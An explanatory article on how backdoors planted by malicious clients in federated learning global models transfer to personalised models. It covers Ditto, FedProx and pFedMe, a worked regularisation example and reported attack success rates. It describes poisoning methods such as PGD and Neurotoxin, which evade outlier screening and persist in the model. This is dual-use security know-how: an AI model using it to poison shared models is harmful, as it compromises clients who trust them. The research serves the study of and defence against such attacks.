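# Backdoor transfer from global to personalised models in federated learning

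## What are global models, personalised models and backdoors in federated learning?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a shared global model. In many newer versions, each client also keeps a personalised model, fitted to its own data, and uses it to make predictions.

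An attacker who joins the training as a client can send manipulated model updates that plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a chosen pattern, in the global model. Backdoor transfer happens when the personalised models also acquire that response, even though the attacker never alters them directly. The extent of the transfer depends on how similar the personalised models are to the global one.

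### One round of federated averaging

The term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and were thinking of phones, where what people type and photograph makes good training data but much of it is too private or too large to upload. Their algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), is still the most widely used way to combine clients' model updates, according to a survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*.

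Training proceeds in rounds. The server first picks a random fraction of the clients and broadcasts to them the current parameters of the global model, the numbers that fix what the network computes. Each selected client trains its copy on its own data for one or more passes, in many small steps that each reduce the error on a batch of examples. It then uploads the changed parameters. Finally the server takes a weighted average, in which a client counts in proportion to the number of examples it holds:

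w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the parameters from client k, nₖ is its number of examples, and n is the total over the selected clients. For example, three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average becomes the new global model, and the next round begins. Many backdoor studies simulate 100 clients and draw ten of them in each of 1,000 rounds. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used this setup for one of its two datasets, and *Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used it for all of its datasets.

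Averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Averaging produced a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters. When they had started from the same parameters and then trained on different samples of 600 digits, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. The broadcast gives clients that common starting point in every round. It also helps an attacker, because whatever one client trains into its copy can survive the averaging, though in weakened form.

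Some experiments use an unweighted version. In *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give all selected clients equal weight so that a malicious client cannot gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. They found that earlier work used the same name for both versions, which is one reason to be careful when comparing attack figures across papers.

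### Data that differ from client to client

If every client held a random sample of all the data, each client's average error would match, in expectation, the average error over the full data. This is the IID (independent and identically distributed) case. Real clients rarely hold such samples. A phone, for example, holds one person's messages, which don't represent the whole population's. Data are non-IID when the clients' datasets differ in distribution, and a client's own error may then be an arbitrarily poor estimate of the overall error.

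Researchers usually have to create differences between clients' data artificially. They usually use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, of which 50,000 are for training. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) divided the training images among 100 clients, 500 each, and drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw is a list of proportions that add up to one, and a number called the concentration parameter, α, controls how uneven the proportions are. All clients end up with the same mix as α grows very large, and each client holds a single class as α approaches zero.

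Fan and colleagues print the class counts for some of their simulated clients. Four of them show what α does (an even split would put 50 images in every cell):

| Client | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 2, α = 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 459 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Client 0, α = 0.5 | 39 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 71 | 42 | 53 | 26 | 204 | 51 |
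| Client 7, α = 0.5 | 37 | 4 | 186 | 225 | 6 | 33 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Client 0, α = 5 | 27 | 75 | 43 | 63 | 34 | 31 | 104 | 40 | 54 | 29 |

The middle setting, α = 0.5, is the usual one, and Qin, Fan, Dao and their colleagues all use it for CIFAR-10. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) still uses it, for medical images. The value is a convention, though, and Dao and colleagues found values from 0.2 to 0.9 in the attack literature. This kind of split also varies only the mix of classes. Qin and colleagues added a different kind of skew with FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each client is one writer, so the same letter has a different shape from client to client.

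Skew in the clients' data lowers accuracy. With the small network that Hsu and colleagues used in 2019, training on pooled data reached 86.0%, while FedAvg fell to 30.1% in the most skewed settings. Having the server carry over momentum from earlier rounds raised this to 76.9%.

### Why clients keep models of their own

Even with a better averaging rule, all clients still share one model. In the table, birds and cats make up 82% of Client 7's images but barely 1% of Client 0's, under the same α. A single model has to compromise between these two mixes of images. Personalised federated learning lets each client keep a model suited to its own mix while still drawing on what the other clients have learned. Its methods fall into two families.

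In full model-sharing, the client receives every parameter of the global model. The standard example is Ditto, in which each client holds two complete networks. The client trains the global model on its data and sends it back, much as in FedAvg. It separately trains a personalised model, which it keeps to itself. This training uses a regularisation term, a penalty that grows as the personalised model moves away from the global one.

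Partial model-sharing splits the network into a shared part and a private part. In FedRep, for instance, clients share the feature extractor, the layers that turn an image into a list of features, while each client trains and keeps its own classification head, the final layer that turns those features into a class. Each client's personalised model combines the shared extractor with its private head, so strictly speaking there is no complete global model.

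In both designs, a client receives information from other clients only through the shared parameters, so an attacker can reach another client's personalised model only through those parameters.

### Backdoors and the attacker's reach

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives an answer chosen by the attacker. For example, an image classifier might label any photograph with a small chequered patch in one corner as a truck, yet still tell cats from birds as well as before. The attacker's chosen answer, here truck, is called the target class.

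A compromised client plants a backdoor by training its copy of the global model on both ordinary examples with their correct labels and triggered examples with the target label. The ordinary examples keep the model accurate, which helps hide the attack. Other kinds of poisoning are easier to notice because they severely reduce accuracy, whereas a backdoor, as Qin and colleagues point out, stays inactive until an input contains the trigger.

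In the usual threat model, the attacker controls only a few clients. Fan and colleagues and Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, both let the attacker control 10 clients out of 100. With ten clients drawn per round, a round includes one compromised client on average, though about a third of rounds include none. The attacker controls everything on the compromised clients, including the training procedure. Qin and colleagues limit the attacker to a single client, which takes part in every tenth round, and let the attacker alter that client's data but not how it trains.

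The server is honest, meaning that it applies its averaging rule as designed, and it may run its own defences. The attacker cannot influence that rule or the choice of clients. In the 2025 benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the server can also inspect every update but has no clean data of its own for testing models.

Every other client is benign, meaning that it trains honestly on clean data. Lyu and colleagues state that the attacker can neither read nor alter a benign client's data, local training or personalisation. The benign client therefore decides how closely to tie its personalised model to the global one, and an experimenter who changes that setting is diagnosing the attack rather than testing a stronger version of it.

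Skewed (non-IID) data can both help and hinder the attacker. Fan and colleagues point out that benign clients' models already differ from one another, so a server that screens for compromised clients may pick out the wrong ones. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also warn that non-IID data undermine standard defences and that attackers can exploit skewed updates. However, parameters that suit a compromised client's data may suit other clients' data badly, and Fan and colleagues note that the global model may then fail to converge where the attacker wants.

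Personalisation also changes the attacker's goal. In ordinary federated learning, every client uses the global model, so the attack succeeds once that model carries the backdoor. When clients use personalised models instead, a backdoor that remains only in the global model is of little use to the attacker. Lyu and colleagues therefore define the goal as a backdoor in the personalised models of benign clients, with normal behaviour on inputs without the trigger.

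### The ordinary attacks

BadNet and Blended are two kinds of trigger used in the experiments. A BadNet trigger is a small fixed patch; Qin and colleagues used a 3 × 3 grid of pixels in the bottom right-hand corner of the image. A Blended trigger is a second picture laid faintly over the whole image; they used a Hello Kitty pattern at a blending ratio of 0.2.

The other three concern what a compromised client does with its model. Among ten clients of equal size, one client's update carries only a tenth of the weight. Model replacement compensates by scaling up the poisoned update until it dominates the average, but this also makes the update conspicuous to a server that screens for outliers. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead keeps the poisoned model within a small distance of the last global model, so that the update looks ordinary. Neurotoxin places the backdoor in parameters that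 benign training hardly changes, so that later clean updates overwrite less of it. Lyu and colleagues observe that the designers of these methods aimed to poison only the shared model and did not account for clients that go on to train their own models.

### Reading an attack success rate

Two measurements describe the outcome of an attack. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that a model assigns to the target class. Studies of personalised learning average both over the clients' personalised models, though Lyu and colleagues include only benign clients.

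A model with no backdoor can still have an attack success rate (ASR) above zero if the test images include the target class. If the trigger is stamped on 1,000 test images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the target class is truck, a perfect model with no backdoor still classifies the 100 truck images as trucks, so its ASR is 10%. With a hundred equally sized classes, its ASR would be 1%.

Measurements without any attack are close to this. Across ten personalisation methods, Lyu and colleagues recorded ASRs of 6.5 to 11.5% on CIFAR-10, 8.7 to 10.5% on Fashion-MNIST (ten classes of clothing) and 0.9 to 1.8% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In control runs by Fan and colleagues, where no client had planted a backdoor, ASRs on CIFAR-10 were 10.1 to 11.1%. An ASR near 10% in these two studies' ten-class experiments therefore means no measurable backdoor. Intermediate values also need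 correcting for this baseline. At an ASR of 55%, for example, the trigger has diverted about half of the images that did not already belong to the target class, since (55 − 10) / 90 = 0.5.

The floor holds only for the average across clients. If each client's test images have the same class mix as its training images, and the target class is ship, then at α = 0.5 Client 0 would show about 41% without any backdoor, and Client 7 would show almost 0%.

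The 10% floor does not hold in every paper either. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, some of the ASRs on CIFAR-10 are below 2%, and two of the defences reduce the ASR of one attack to 0.0%. A working classifier would be unlikely to score that low if the test still included real images of the target class, so they presumably exclude those images, which puts their floor near zero. The floor also depends on the kind of trigger. When Dao and colleagues tried triggers that an attacker had optimised against the global model, the ASR on CIFAR-10 reached 60% before any client had begun to poison its training. They think such triggers imitate features that the model already associates with the target class. The 10% floor is a safe baseline for fixed patterns like BadNet and Blended, but the ASR of an optimised trigger has to be compared with the ASR of the same trigger on a model that nobody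 has attacked.

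## How does regularisation pull a client's model toward the global model, and why could it carry a backdoor?

In full model-sharing, the regularisation term links a client's personalised model to other clients' training by penalising the distance between its parameters and those of the global model. This penalty does not depend on what the parameters make the network do. A backdoor in the global model is stored in its parameters, so a client's model that moves toward the global model may pick up the backdoor along with what is useful.

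### The general objective

Each client i looks for parameters θᵢ that make this sum as small as possible:

Lᵢ(θᵢ) + (λ/2) · ‖θᵢ − w‖²

Lᵢ is the local loss, the average error on the client's own data, and w stands for the parameters of the global model. The squared distance ‖θᵢ − w‖² adds up the squared differences between the two models, parameter by parameter. The regularisation strength λ sets the price of that distance. Training lowers the sum in small steps, each of which changes the parameters like this:

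θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · [∇Lᵢ(θᵢ) + λ(θᵢ − w)]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient, the direction in which the local loss rises fastest. The gradient term fits the model to the client's data. The other term moves each parameter toward its value in the global model, and further when the gap is wider. At λ = 0 this term vanishes and the client learns only from its own data. With a very large λ, the client ends up with the global model.

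Qin and colleagues write Ditto's penalty without the square and the factor of ½, so the same λ may pull a client's model toward the global model with different strength in different papers.

### FedProx

FedProx uses this penalty to stabilise the training of one global model when clients differ in their data and hardware, a purpose that has little to do with personalisation (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018, *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*). Under FedAvg, every selected client makes the same number of passes over its data. On non-IID data, many passes move each client's model toward its own optimum, and the averaged model may then converge badly or not at all. The server also commonly drops slow devices that don't finish in time. FedProx accepts their unfinished work, and the penalty limits how far any client's model moves from the global model in a single round.

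A FedProx round works like a FedAvg round, except that each selected client approximately minimises its local loss plus the penalty. The client starts from the global model it has just received, trains with a penalty based on the distance from that model, and uploads the resulting model. With λ = 0 and ordinary gradient steps, FedProx is the same as FedAvg. In highly heterogeneous settings, FedProx improved test accuracy over FedAvg by an average of 22 percentage points.

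This procedure does not give a client a model to keep, but some later studies call FedProx a personalisation method. Fan and colleagues count it among the full model-sharing methods, while Qin and colleagues leave it out of the six methods they test. In Fan and colleagues' procedure, a selected client trains its copy of the global model on the ordinary loss, then trains a personalised model with the method under study, and returns only the copy. Their FedProx penalty therefore acts on a model that the client keeps, so their version closely resembles Ditto.

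### Ditto

In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) built the separation into the method from the start. A selected client receives the global model and first trains a copy of it on the plain local loss, as in FedAvg. It then trains its personalised model for some steps on the local loss plus the penalty, with distance measured from the global model it received. The client uploads only the change in the copy. Training of the personalised model resumes from where it stopped the last time the client took part, so the client has to store that model between rounds.

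Fan and colleagues mention that a client may first train its copy of the global model and then use the updated copy as the reference for its personalised model. In that case, the reference has already had some training on clean data.

In Ditto, the personalised models never leave their clients, so λ doesn't affect how the global model develops. An experimenter can therefore change λ without altering the attack on the global model, and any resulting change in the personalised models' ASR must come from their link to the global model. This isn't possible in pFedMe or the original form of FedProx, because λ also affects what clients upload.

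### pFedMe

pFedMe reverses the order. Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, replaced each client's loss with the lowest value that the client can reach while paying for its distance from w:

Fᵢ(w) = min over θ of [ Lᵢ(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − w‖² ]

This function of w is the Moreau envelope of the loss. Ditto trains its global model to have a low average error when clients use it unchanged, whereas pFedMe trains its global model so that each client can find a good model near it.

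The server sends w to all clients, and each makes a local copy. The client draws a small batch of data and solves the problem in the brackets approximately, which gives it a personalised model close to the copy. Only then does it move the copy a little toward the personalised model:

copy ← copy − ηλ · (copy − θ)

The client repeats the two steps several times, and the server collects the copies from a random sample of clients. The personalised model stays on the client. It can be computed without its versions from earlier rounds, because the current copy and the client's data determine it. When the bracketed problem is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, a careful search reaches that point from any start.

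Dinh and colleagues used about five gradient steps to find the personalised model in their experiments. Each client repeated the pair of steps 20 times per round, and λ was between 15 and 30. With λ = 15 and η = 0.005, the values they used when testing other settings, each repetition moves the copy 7.5% of the way to the personalised model.

So λ has two roles in pFedMe, and at λ = 0 the global copy would never move. Dinh and colleagues exclude that value because it would mean no federated learning at all. Removing the term from pFedMe while still having a global model to attack requires training the global copy another way, for example on the ordinary loss, as in Fan and colleagues' procedure.

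### A worked example in one direction

The numbers that follow are made up for illustration. Let θ be the personalised model's position along one direction in parameter space. A smooth loss is roughly a parabola near its minimum, so let the local loss be (h/2)(θ − a)² and the penalty (λ/2)(θ − g)². Training on the clean data alone would put the client at a, and the global model is at g. The curvature h measures how quickly the loss on clean data grows as the client moves away from a.

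At the minimum the two pulls cancel, h(θ − a) + λ(θ − g) = 0, which gives

θ = (ha + λg) / (h + λ)

This is a weighted average of the two positions. Li and colleagues analyse Ditto on a one-dimensional problem of the same form, with h = 1.

If a = 0 (no backdoor) and g = 1 (the backdoor exactly as the global model has it), the client's share of the backdoor is λ/(h + λ). When clean data strongly constrain the direction (h = 1), a penalty of λ = 0.1 gives the client 9% of the backdoor. When clean data barely constrain it (h = 0.01), the same penalty gives the client 91%. Reducing λ to 0.01 in that case still leaves 50%, and at λ = 0 the share is zero.

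The share depends only on the ratio of λ to h, so a penalty that looks weak next to the client's main task can dominate along a direction that the main task barely constrains. A large penalty can dominate even along directions that the client's data constrain strongly. At λ = 15, a value from the pFedMe experiments, the share at h = 1 is 94%. Dinh and colleagues' convergence proof for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, requires λ to be at least √(8L² + 1), where L is an upper limit on the curvature. Under that condition, the share in this example is at least 74% along every direction. In practice, they tuned λ by experiment for each dataset.

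### Do clean data constrain a backdoor?

The result in the example depends on h, and there are reasons to expect h to be small. A benign client has no images with the trigger, so its data can oppose the backdoor only where the backdoor interferes with ordinary images. An attacker who wants to stay hidden also tries to avoid this interference.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Backdoor Vectors*. They fine-tuned a large pre-trained image model twice, once on clean data and once with a backdoor, and subtracted the clean model's parameters from the backdoored model's. The difference is a direction in parameter space that represents the backdoor, like the single direction in the example. As they added more of it to the clean model, the ASR climbed steeply while accuracy on clean images stayed stable, which suggests that h is small along this direction.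 Their models were much larger than the networks in most federated experiments and had extensive pre-training, which makes this kind of parameter arithmetic work better, so the finding may only partly apply to those experiments.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, reach a related conclusion by calculation. They study a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two classes of random data. An attacker adds a trigger to a fraction of the examples in one class and flips their labels. For small fractions, the loss in clean accuracy grows only with the square of the fraction, so poisoning 1% causes a loss on the order of one in ten thousand. This supports a small h only indirectly, because the poison does shift the neuron's outputs for both clean classes, but the resulting gains and losses in accuracy cancel out on average.

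Some attacks, such as Neurotoxin, deliberately target weakly constrained directions. Many such directions exist, because a small number of parameters account for most of the size of benign clients' combined gradient. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested Neurotoxin on a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts. An ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy 11 rounds after the attacker left, while Neurotoxin's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. They explain the difference with a toy case in which the backdoor depends on a single weight. If benign clients also use that weight, any of their updates may erase the attacker's value, so it becomes less likely to survive with every round.

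A small gradient doesn't always mean a small h. In the parabola, the gradient is h(θ − a), which is also small when the model is already near the clean optimum. But a backdoor that survives many rounds of clean training, as Neurotoxin's did in 2022, probably does lie where clean data pull weakly. At the same λ, one attack's backdoor could then transfer almost completely and another's hardly at all.

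### A few steps at a time

A client rarely reaches the minimum in one round. With learning rate η, each step closes a fraction η(h + λ) of the remaining gap. Fan and colleagues train personalised models for 15 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and use λ = 0.1 for Ditto and FedProx. At h = 0.01, each step closes 1.1% of the remaining gap, so 15 steps close about 15% of the initial gap. A client that began without the backdoor would have 14% of it after one round, compared with 91% at the minimum.

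Repeated participation makes up the difference if the client keeps its model between sessions, as in Ditto. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients in each of 1,000 rounds, each client takes part about 100 times. The next table shows the share of the backdoor in the client's model after 1, 10 and 100 sessions of 15 steps each. The last column is for a client that starts one session from the backdoored global model.

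| h | λ | At the minimum | Clean start, 1 session | Clean start, 10 sessions | Clean start, 100 sessions | Start from global model, 1 session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 8% | 9% | 9% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 91% | 14% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 1% | 13% | 48% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |

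A weaker penalty lowers the minimum and also slows the approach to it. After ten sessions at h = 0.01, the client with λ = 0.1 has 74% of the backdoor and the client with λ = 0.01 has 13%, a much wider gap than the one between their minima. An experiment that stops early will therefore make a weak penalty look safer than it is in the long run.

The last column shows that when clean data barely constrain the direction, a client that starts from the global model keeps 99% of the backdoor after one session at every value of λ, including zero. Copying the global model passes on the backdoor even without a regularisation penalty, and 15 clean steps remove almost none of it. If the client copied the global model only once and then trained alone for 100 sessions, it would still have 22% of the backdoor.

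The client model's starting point therefore matters as much as λ. A Ditto client that keeps its own model from round to round can acquire the backdoor only through the penalty, unless it copied the global model after the attack began. In the original FedProx method, a client starts from the global model in every round it joins.

The choice of reference in Ditto has a smaller effect. If the client first trains its copy of the global model for 15 clean steps and then measures distance from that copy, the copy falls only from 1 to 0.985 at h = 0.01, so the reference still contains nearly the whole backdoor. At h = 1 it falls to 0.21, but a client would have taken on little of the backdoor along such a direction anyway.

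### What the example assumes

Unlike a parabola, a neural network's loss can have many low points, and its curvature changes from place to place. Where a client's model ends up may therefore depend on the path it takes during training as well as on λ.

The example also assumes that directions are independent, so that moving along one doesn't change the pull along the others. Earlier work cited in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives this some support. It identified a right angle between the gradients of the backdoor task and the ordinary task as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. At a right angle, a small step on clean data leaves the backdoor's loss unchanged to a first approximation. But the tasks may not stay separate over thousands of steps, because the gradients change along the way.

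Independence is least plausible within the backdoor itself, because a network multiplies the effects of its layers. The neuron Seddik and Seddik study can detect a trigger through a term of the form (β/2)(u·x)², where x is the input, u is the direction the neuron responds to and β is the strength of its response. Suppose clean training would leave both β and u at zero. A client that took on half of the global model's value for each would have only an eighth of its response, since ½ × (½)² = 1/8.

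The backdoor in the global model also changes over time. Clean updates dilute it when no compromised client takes part, and the next compromised client restores it. If g drops to 0.6, the minimum at h = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 drops from 91% to 55%. The timing of personalisation can matter too. Li and colleagues compared Ditto's alternating updates with fine-tuning personalised models only after global training had ended. Alternating worked better when an attack had corrupted the global model, and they suggest that clients benefit from what they learn in early rounds, before the corruption sets in. They tested attacks that damage accuracy and left backdoors to future work.

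Setting a = 0 assumes that clean data never favour the backdoor. This is reasonable for a chequered patch but may not hold for a trigger that imitates real features of the target class, because training on clean images could teach the client to respond to that trigger even without the penalty.

### From a share of the backdoor to an attack success rate

The ASR need not rise in proportion to θ. Suppose each triggered image switches to the target class once θ passes that image's threshold, and most thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.5. Lowering a client's θ from 0.91 to 0.5 would then hardly change the ASR, but lowering it further to 0.3 would reduce the ASR to almost zero.

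The exact formulas of Seddik and Seddik have this uneven shape. In the version of their neuron that learns no new features, the ASR depends only on the trigger energy, which is the poison fraction multiplied by the square of the trigger's strength. When the classes are far enough apart for a clean accuracy of 97.7%, the ASR is 2% at zero energy, 31% at an energy of 1, 60% at 2, 84% at 4 and 95% at 8, and it can never exceed 99.4%. Doubling the energy from 1 to 2 therefore adds 29 points, while doubling it from 4 to 8 adds only 11. Trigger energy describes what the attacker puts in, not what a benign client inherits, so these figures illustrate the shape but cannot be used to convert a θ into an ASR.

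Pawlak and colleagues come closer to measuring that conversion. They averaged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, which leaves a tenth of the backdoor in the result. With a fixed trigger pattern, the ASR was 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0.3% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. With a trigger optimised against the original pre-trained model, it was 27% and 84% respectively. Depending on the trigger, the same tenth can therefore have almost no effect or allow a largely successful attack. However, the optimised triggers also work to some extent on averages of clean models, so part of the 84% doesn't come from the inherited tenth.

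### Predictions for changing the term

Weakening the penalty should reduce transfer, but by very different amounts for different backdoors. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes the client's model from 91% to 50% of the way to the global model in a direction that clean data barely constrain, and from 9% to 1% in one they constrain strongly. If the ASR drops only once transfer falls below a threshold, a moderate cut in λ may leave it almost unchanged. Lowering λ also reduces the useful knowledge the client gets from other clients, because the penalty transmits it by the same mechanism.

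Removing the penalty should bring a Ditto client's ASR down to its baseline if the client's model has never started from a backdoored global model. The ASR should fall much less if the client starts each session from a fresh copy of the global model. For FedProx in its original form, removing the penalty gives FedAvg, in which clients still receive the backdoor with every broadcast. A large fall in ASR after removal would therefore show that the penalty was the main route in that set-up, including its choice of starting point, but not that it is the only possible route.

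Reweighted regularisation gives each direction j its own strength λⱼ, so the client's share along that direction is λⱼ/(hⱼ + λⱼ). If the directions that hold the backdoor get more weight, transfer should rise even where training on clean data works against it. At hⱼ = 1, for example, raising λⱼ from 0.1 to 10 lifts the share from 9% to 91%. Lower weights on the same directions should protect the client and leave the rest of the model as close to the global one as before. Either change requires knowing which parameters matter to the backdoor, which a benign client that has never seen the trigger does not know.

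A client could instead use its clean data to choose the penalty weights. Li and colleagues tried a penalty for personalised models based on Fisher information, which estimates how strongly a model's predictions depend on each parameter. It did not improve on the plain penalty and took more computation, but they were not testing for backdoors. In the quadratic example, the Fisher information from a client's clean data would correspond roughly to h. If each λⱼ is a tenth of hⱼ, the share is 9% along every direction. With a uniform λ of 0.1, the share is 9% along a direction with h = 1 and 91% along one with h = 0.01. A Fisher-weighted penalty should therefore let through less of a backdoor than a uniform one when the backdoor lies along directions that clean data barely constrain.

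## How much of a planted backdoor reaches personalised models?

When clients use the regularisation with its designers' settings, most of an ordinary backdoor usually reaches their personalised models. Fan and colleagues measured both kinds of model in the same runs and found ASRs of 90 to 95% in the global model and 69 to 80% in the personalised ones. Two earlier studies of the same methods found ASRs from 19% to almost 100%, excluding one attack that often failed completely. This range is hard to interpret because a low ASR can mean either that little of the backdoor was transferred through the penalty or that the global model contained little of it to begin with.

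### Global and personalised models from the same runs

Fan and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with the usual set-up of 100 clients, ten of them compromised, with ten drawn in each of 1,000 rounds and α = 0.5. Every model was a ResNet10, a small image classifier with ten layers. In training, compromised clients gave the backdoor a weight of 0.2 and ordinary images 0.8. λ was 0.1 for Ditto and FedProx, but Fan and colleagues do not report it for pFedMe. They also do not name the dataset beside the paired results, but the personalised figures for FedProx and Ditto are identical to those in their CIFAR-10 comparison.

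| Attack | Method | Global model ASR (%) | Personalised models ASR (%) | Share of the effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | FedProx | 94.08 | 71.30 | 73% |
| Neurotoxin | Ditto | 95.02 | 69.00 | 69% |
| Neurotoxin | pFedMe | 90.26 | 77.90 | 85% |
| PGD | FedProx | 93.36 | 74.54 | 77% |
| PGD | Ditto | 92.46 | 72.23 | 75% |
| PGD | pFedMe | 93.24 | 80.23 | 84% |

The last column is the ratio of the two ASRs after subtracting the 10% floor from each. It measures the backdoor's effect on predictions, which may not match the share of the backdoor's parameters that a client has taken on.

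The global figures also give a rough idea of the noise. Clients never upload their personalised models in this procedure, so the choice of personalisation method should not affect the global model. Neurotoxin's global ASR still varied from 90.3 to 95.0%, which suggests that chance alone can move a result by about five points. The gaps of 12 to 26 points between global and personalised models are well beyond that, but the two-point gap between Ditto and FedProx is within it. pFedMe's personalised models scored 6 to 9 points higher than the others, but without its λ we cannot tell whether a tighter penalty was the reason.

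Fan and colleagues conclude that the regularisation term alone is not enough to transfer the backdoor. That conclusion takes the attacker's view, but even the lowest ASR in the table, 69%, is serious for a client, because it means the trigger makes the model assign the target class to about two in three images from other classes. The averages may include the ten compromised clients. If they do, and all ten had an ASR of 100%, the 69% average would fall to 65.6% for the benign clients alone.

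Fan and colleagues got similar results on Ditto with other ordinary attacks: model replacement, two attacks that split the trigger among the compromised clients, and one that targets the layers most important to the backdoor. Across all six attacks, Ditto's ASR on CIFAR-10 was between 69.0% and 79.2%.

The dataset made more difference. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, Neurotoxin reached 81.10% on Ditto and PGD 83.42%. On CIFAR-100 they reached 65.15% and 58.70%. Neurotoxin's drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 comes almost entirely from the lower floor, which is 1% with a hundred classes. After correction for the floor, its trigger diverted 66% of the eligible images on CIFAR-10 and 65% on CIFAR-100. PGD's corrected rate still fell, from 69% to 58%. The paper has no global-model figures for SVHN or CIFAR-100, so PGD may have planted a weaker backdoor on CIFAR-100 to begin with.

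### Ditto compared with federated averaging

In the 2023 experiments by Qin and colleagues, the attacker had far fewer opportunities, with one client in every tenth round. Half of that client's images had the trigger, which came to only 0.55% of all the training images. Qin and colleagues measured the ASR on every other client and averaged three runs. Their λ for Ditto was 0.1, and they used two networks, ResNet-18 and a much smaller one with two convolutional layers (ConvNet). These are the CIFAR-10 results:

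| Network | Trigger | FedAvg ASR (%) | Ditto ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNet | 89.2 | 85.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 97.5 | 95.6 |
| ConvNet | BadNet | 76.5 | 71.2 |
| ConvNet | Blended | 76.7 | 76.8 |

Ditto trains its global model much as FedAvg does, so the FedAvg column approximates the global model's ASR in a Ditto run. By this estimate, personalisation lowered ASR by at most five points, and in one case did not lower it.

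Two other full model-sharing methods, plain fine-tuning of the global model and FedEM, gave no protection either. In FedEM, each client mixes several shared models in its own proportions. Only pFedMe did better. Qin and colleagues think this is because pFedMe rarely updates the global copy, which gives the compromised client fewer chances to plant the backdoor. When they increased local training from three passes over the data to six, pFedMe's ASR rose by 15%. Its apparent resistance therefore came at least partly from a weaker backdoor in the global model.

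Fan and colleagues' results differ on the same comparison, with Ditto's ASR 6 to 18 points below FedAvg's for five of the six attacks and higher only for model replacement. The gap between Ditto and the global model may be even wider, because their FedAvg column may describe clients' copies after some local training. Neurotoxin scored 80.5% in that column but 90 to 95% on the global models in the paired results.

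### Ordinary attacks on four datasets

Lyu and colleagues (2024) ran a broader study, with ten personalisation methods and four datasets. Three contain images. The fourth, N-BaIoT, contains network traffic from nine smart devices, and the model sorts this traffic into eleven classes. As in the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the attacker controlled 10 of 100 clients and the server selected 10 clients per round. The next table groups four of the ordinary attacks: plain poisoning by several clients, PGD, Neurotoxin, and CerP, which adjusts its trigger slightly to make the poisoned updates less conspicuous. Model replacement has its own columns because its results were so different.

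| Dataset | Network | α | Rounds | Ditto, four attacks (%) | Ditto, model replacement (%) | pFedMe, four attacks (%) | pFedMe, model replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 0.1 | 100 | 38.3–51.6 | 10.8 | 19.0–28.6 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.5 | 200 | 60.0–72.1 | 54.3 | 73.3–85.9 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 0.5 | 300 | 84.9–96.9 | 41.8 | 45.4–50.5 | 14.4 |
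| N-BaIoT | Four fully connected layers | 0.1 | 150 | 92.3–99.9 | 32.8 | 74.2–99.3 | 19.3 |

On Fashion-MNIST, model replacement left all ten methods with an attack success rate (ASR) of about 9 to 11%, at most a couple of points above their ASR without an attack. The attack probably never established a backdoor in the global model, in which case these figures don't measure transfer. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor did reach Ditto's personalised models, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9 to 87.5%, which clients might notice. The scaling factor may matter here, since Lyu and colleagues multiplied the poisoned update by 20, while Fan and colleagues multiplied it by 10 and got an ASR of 70.0% on Ditto with little loss of accuracy.

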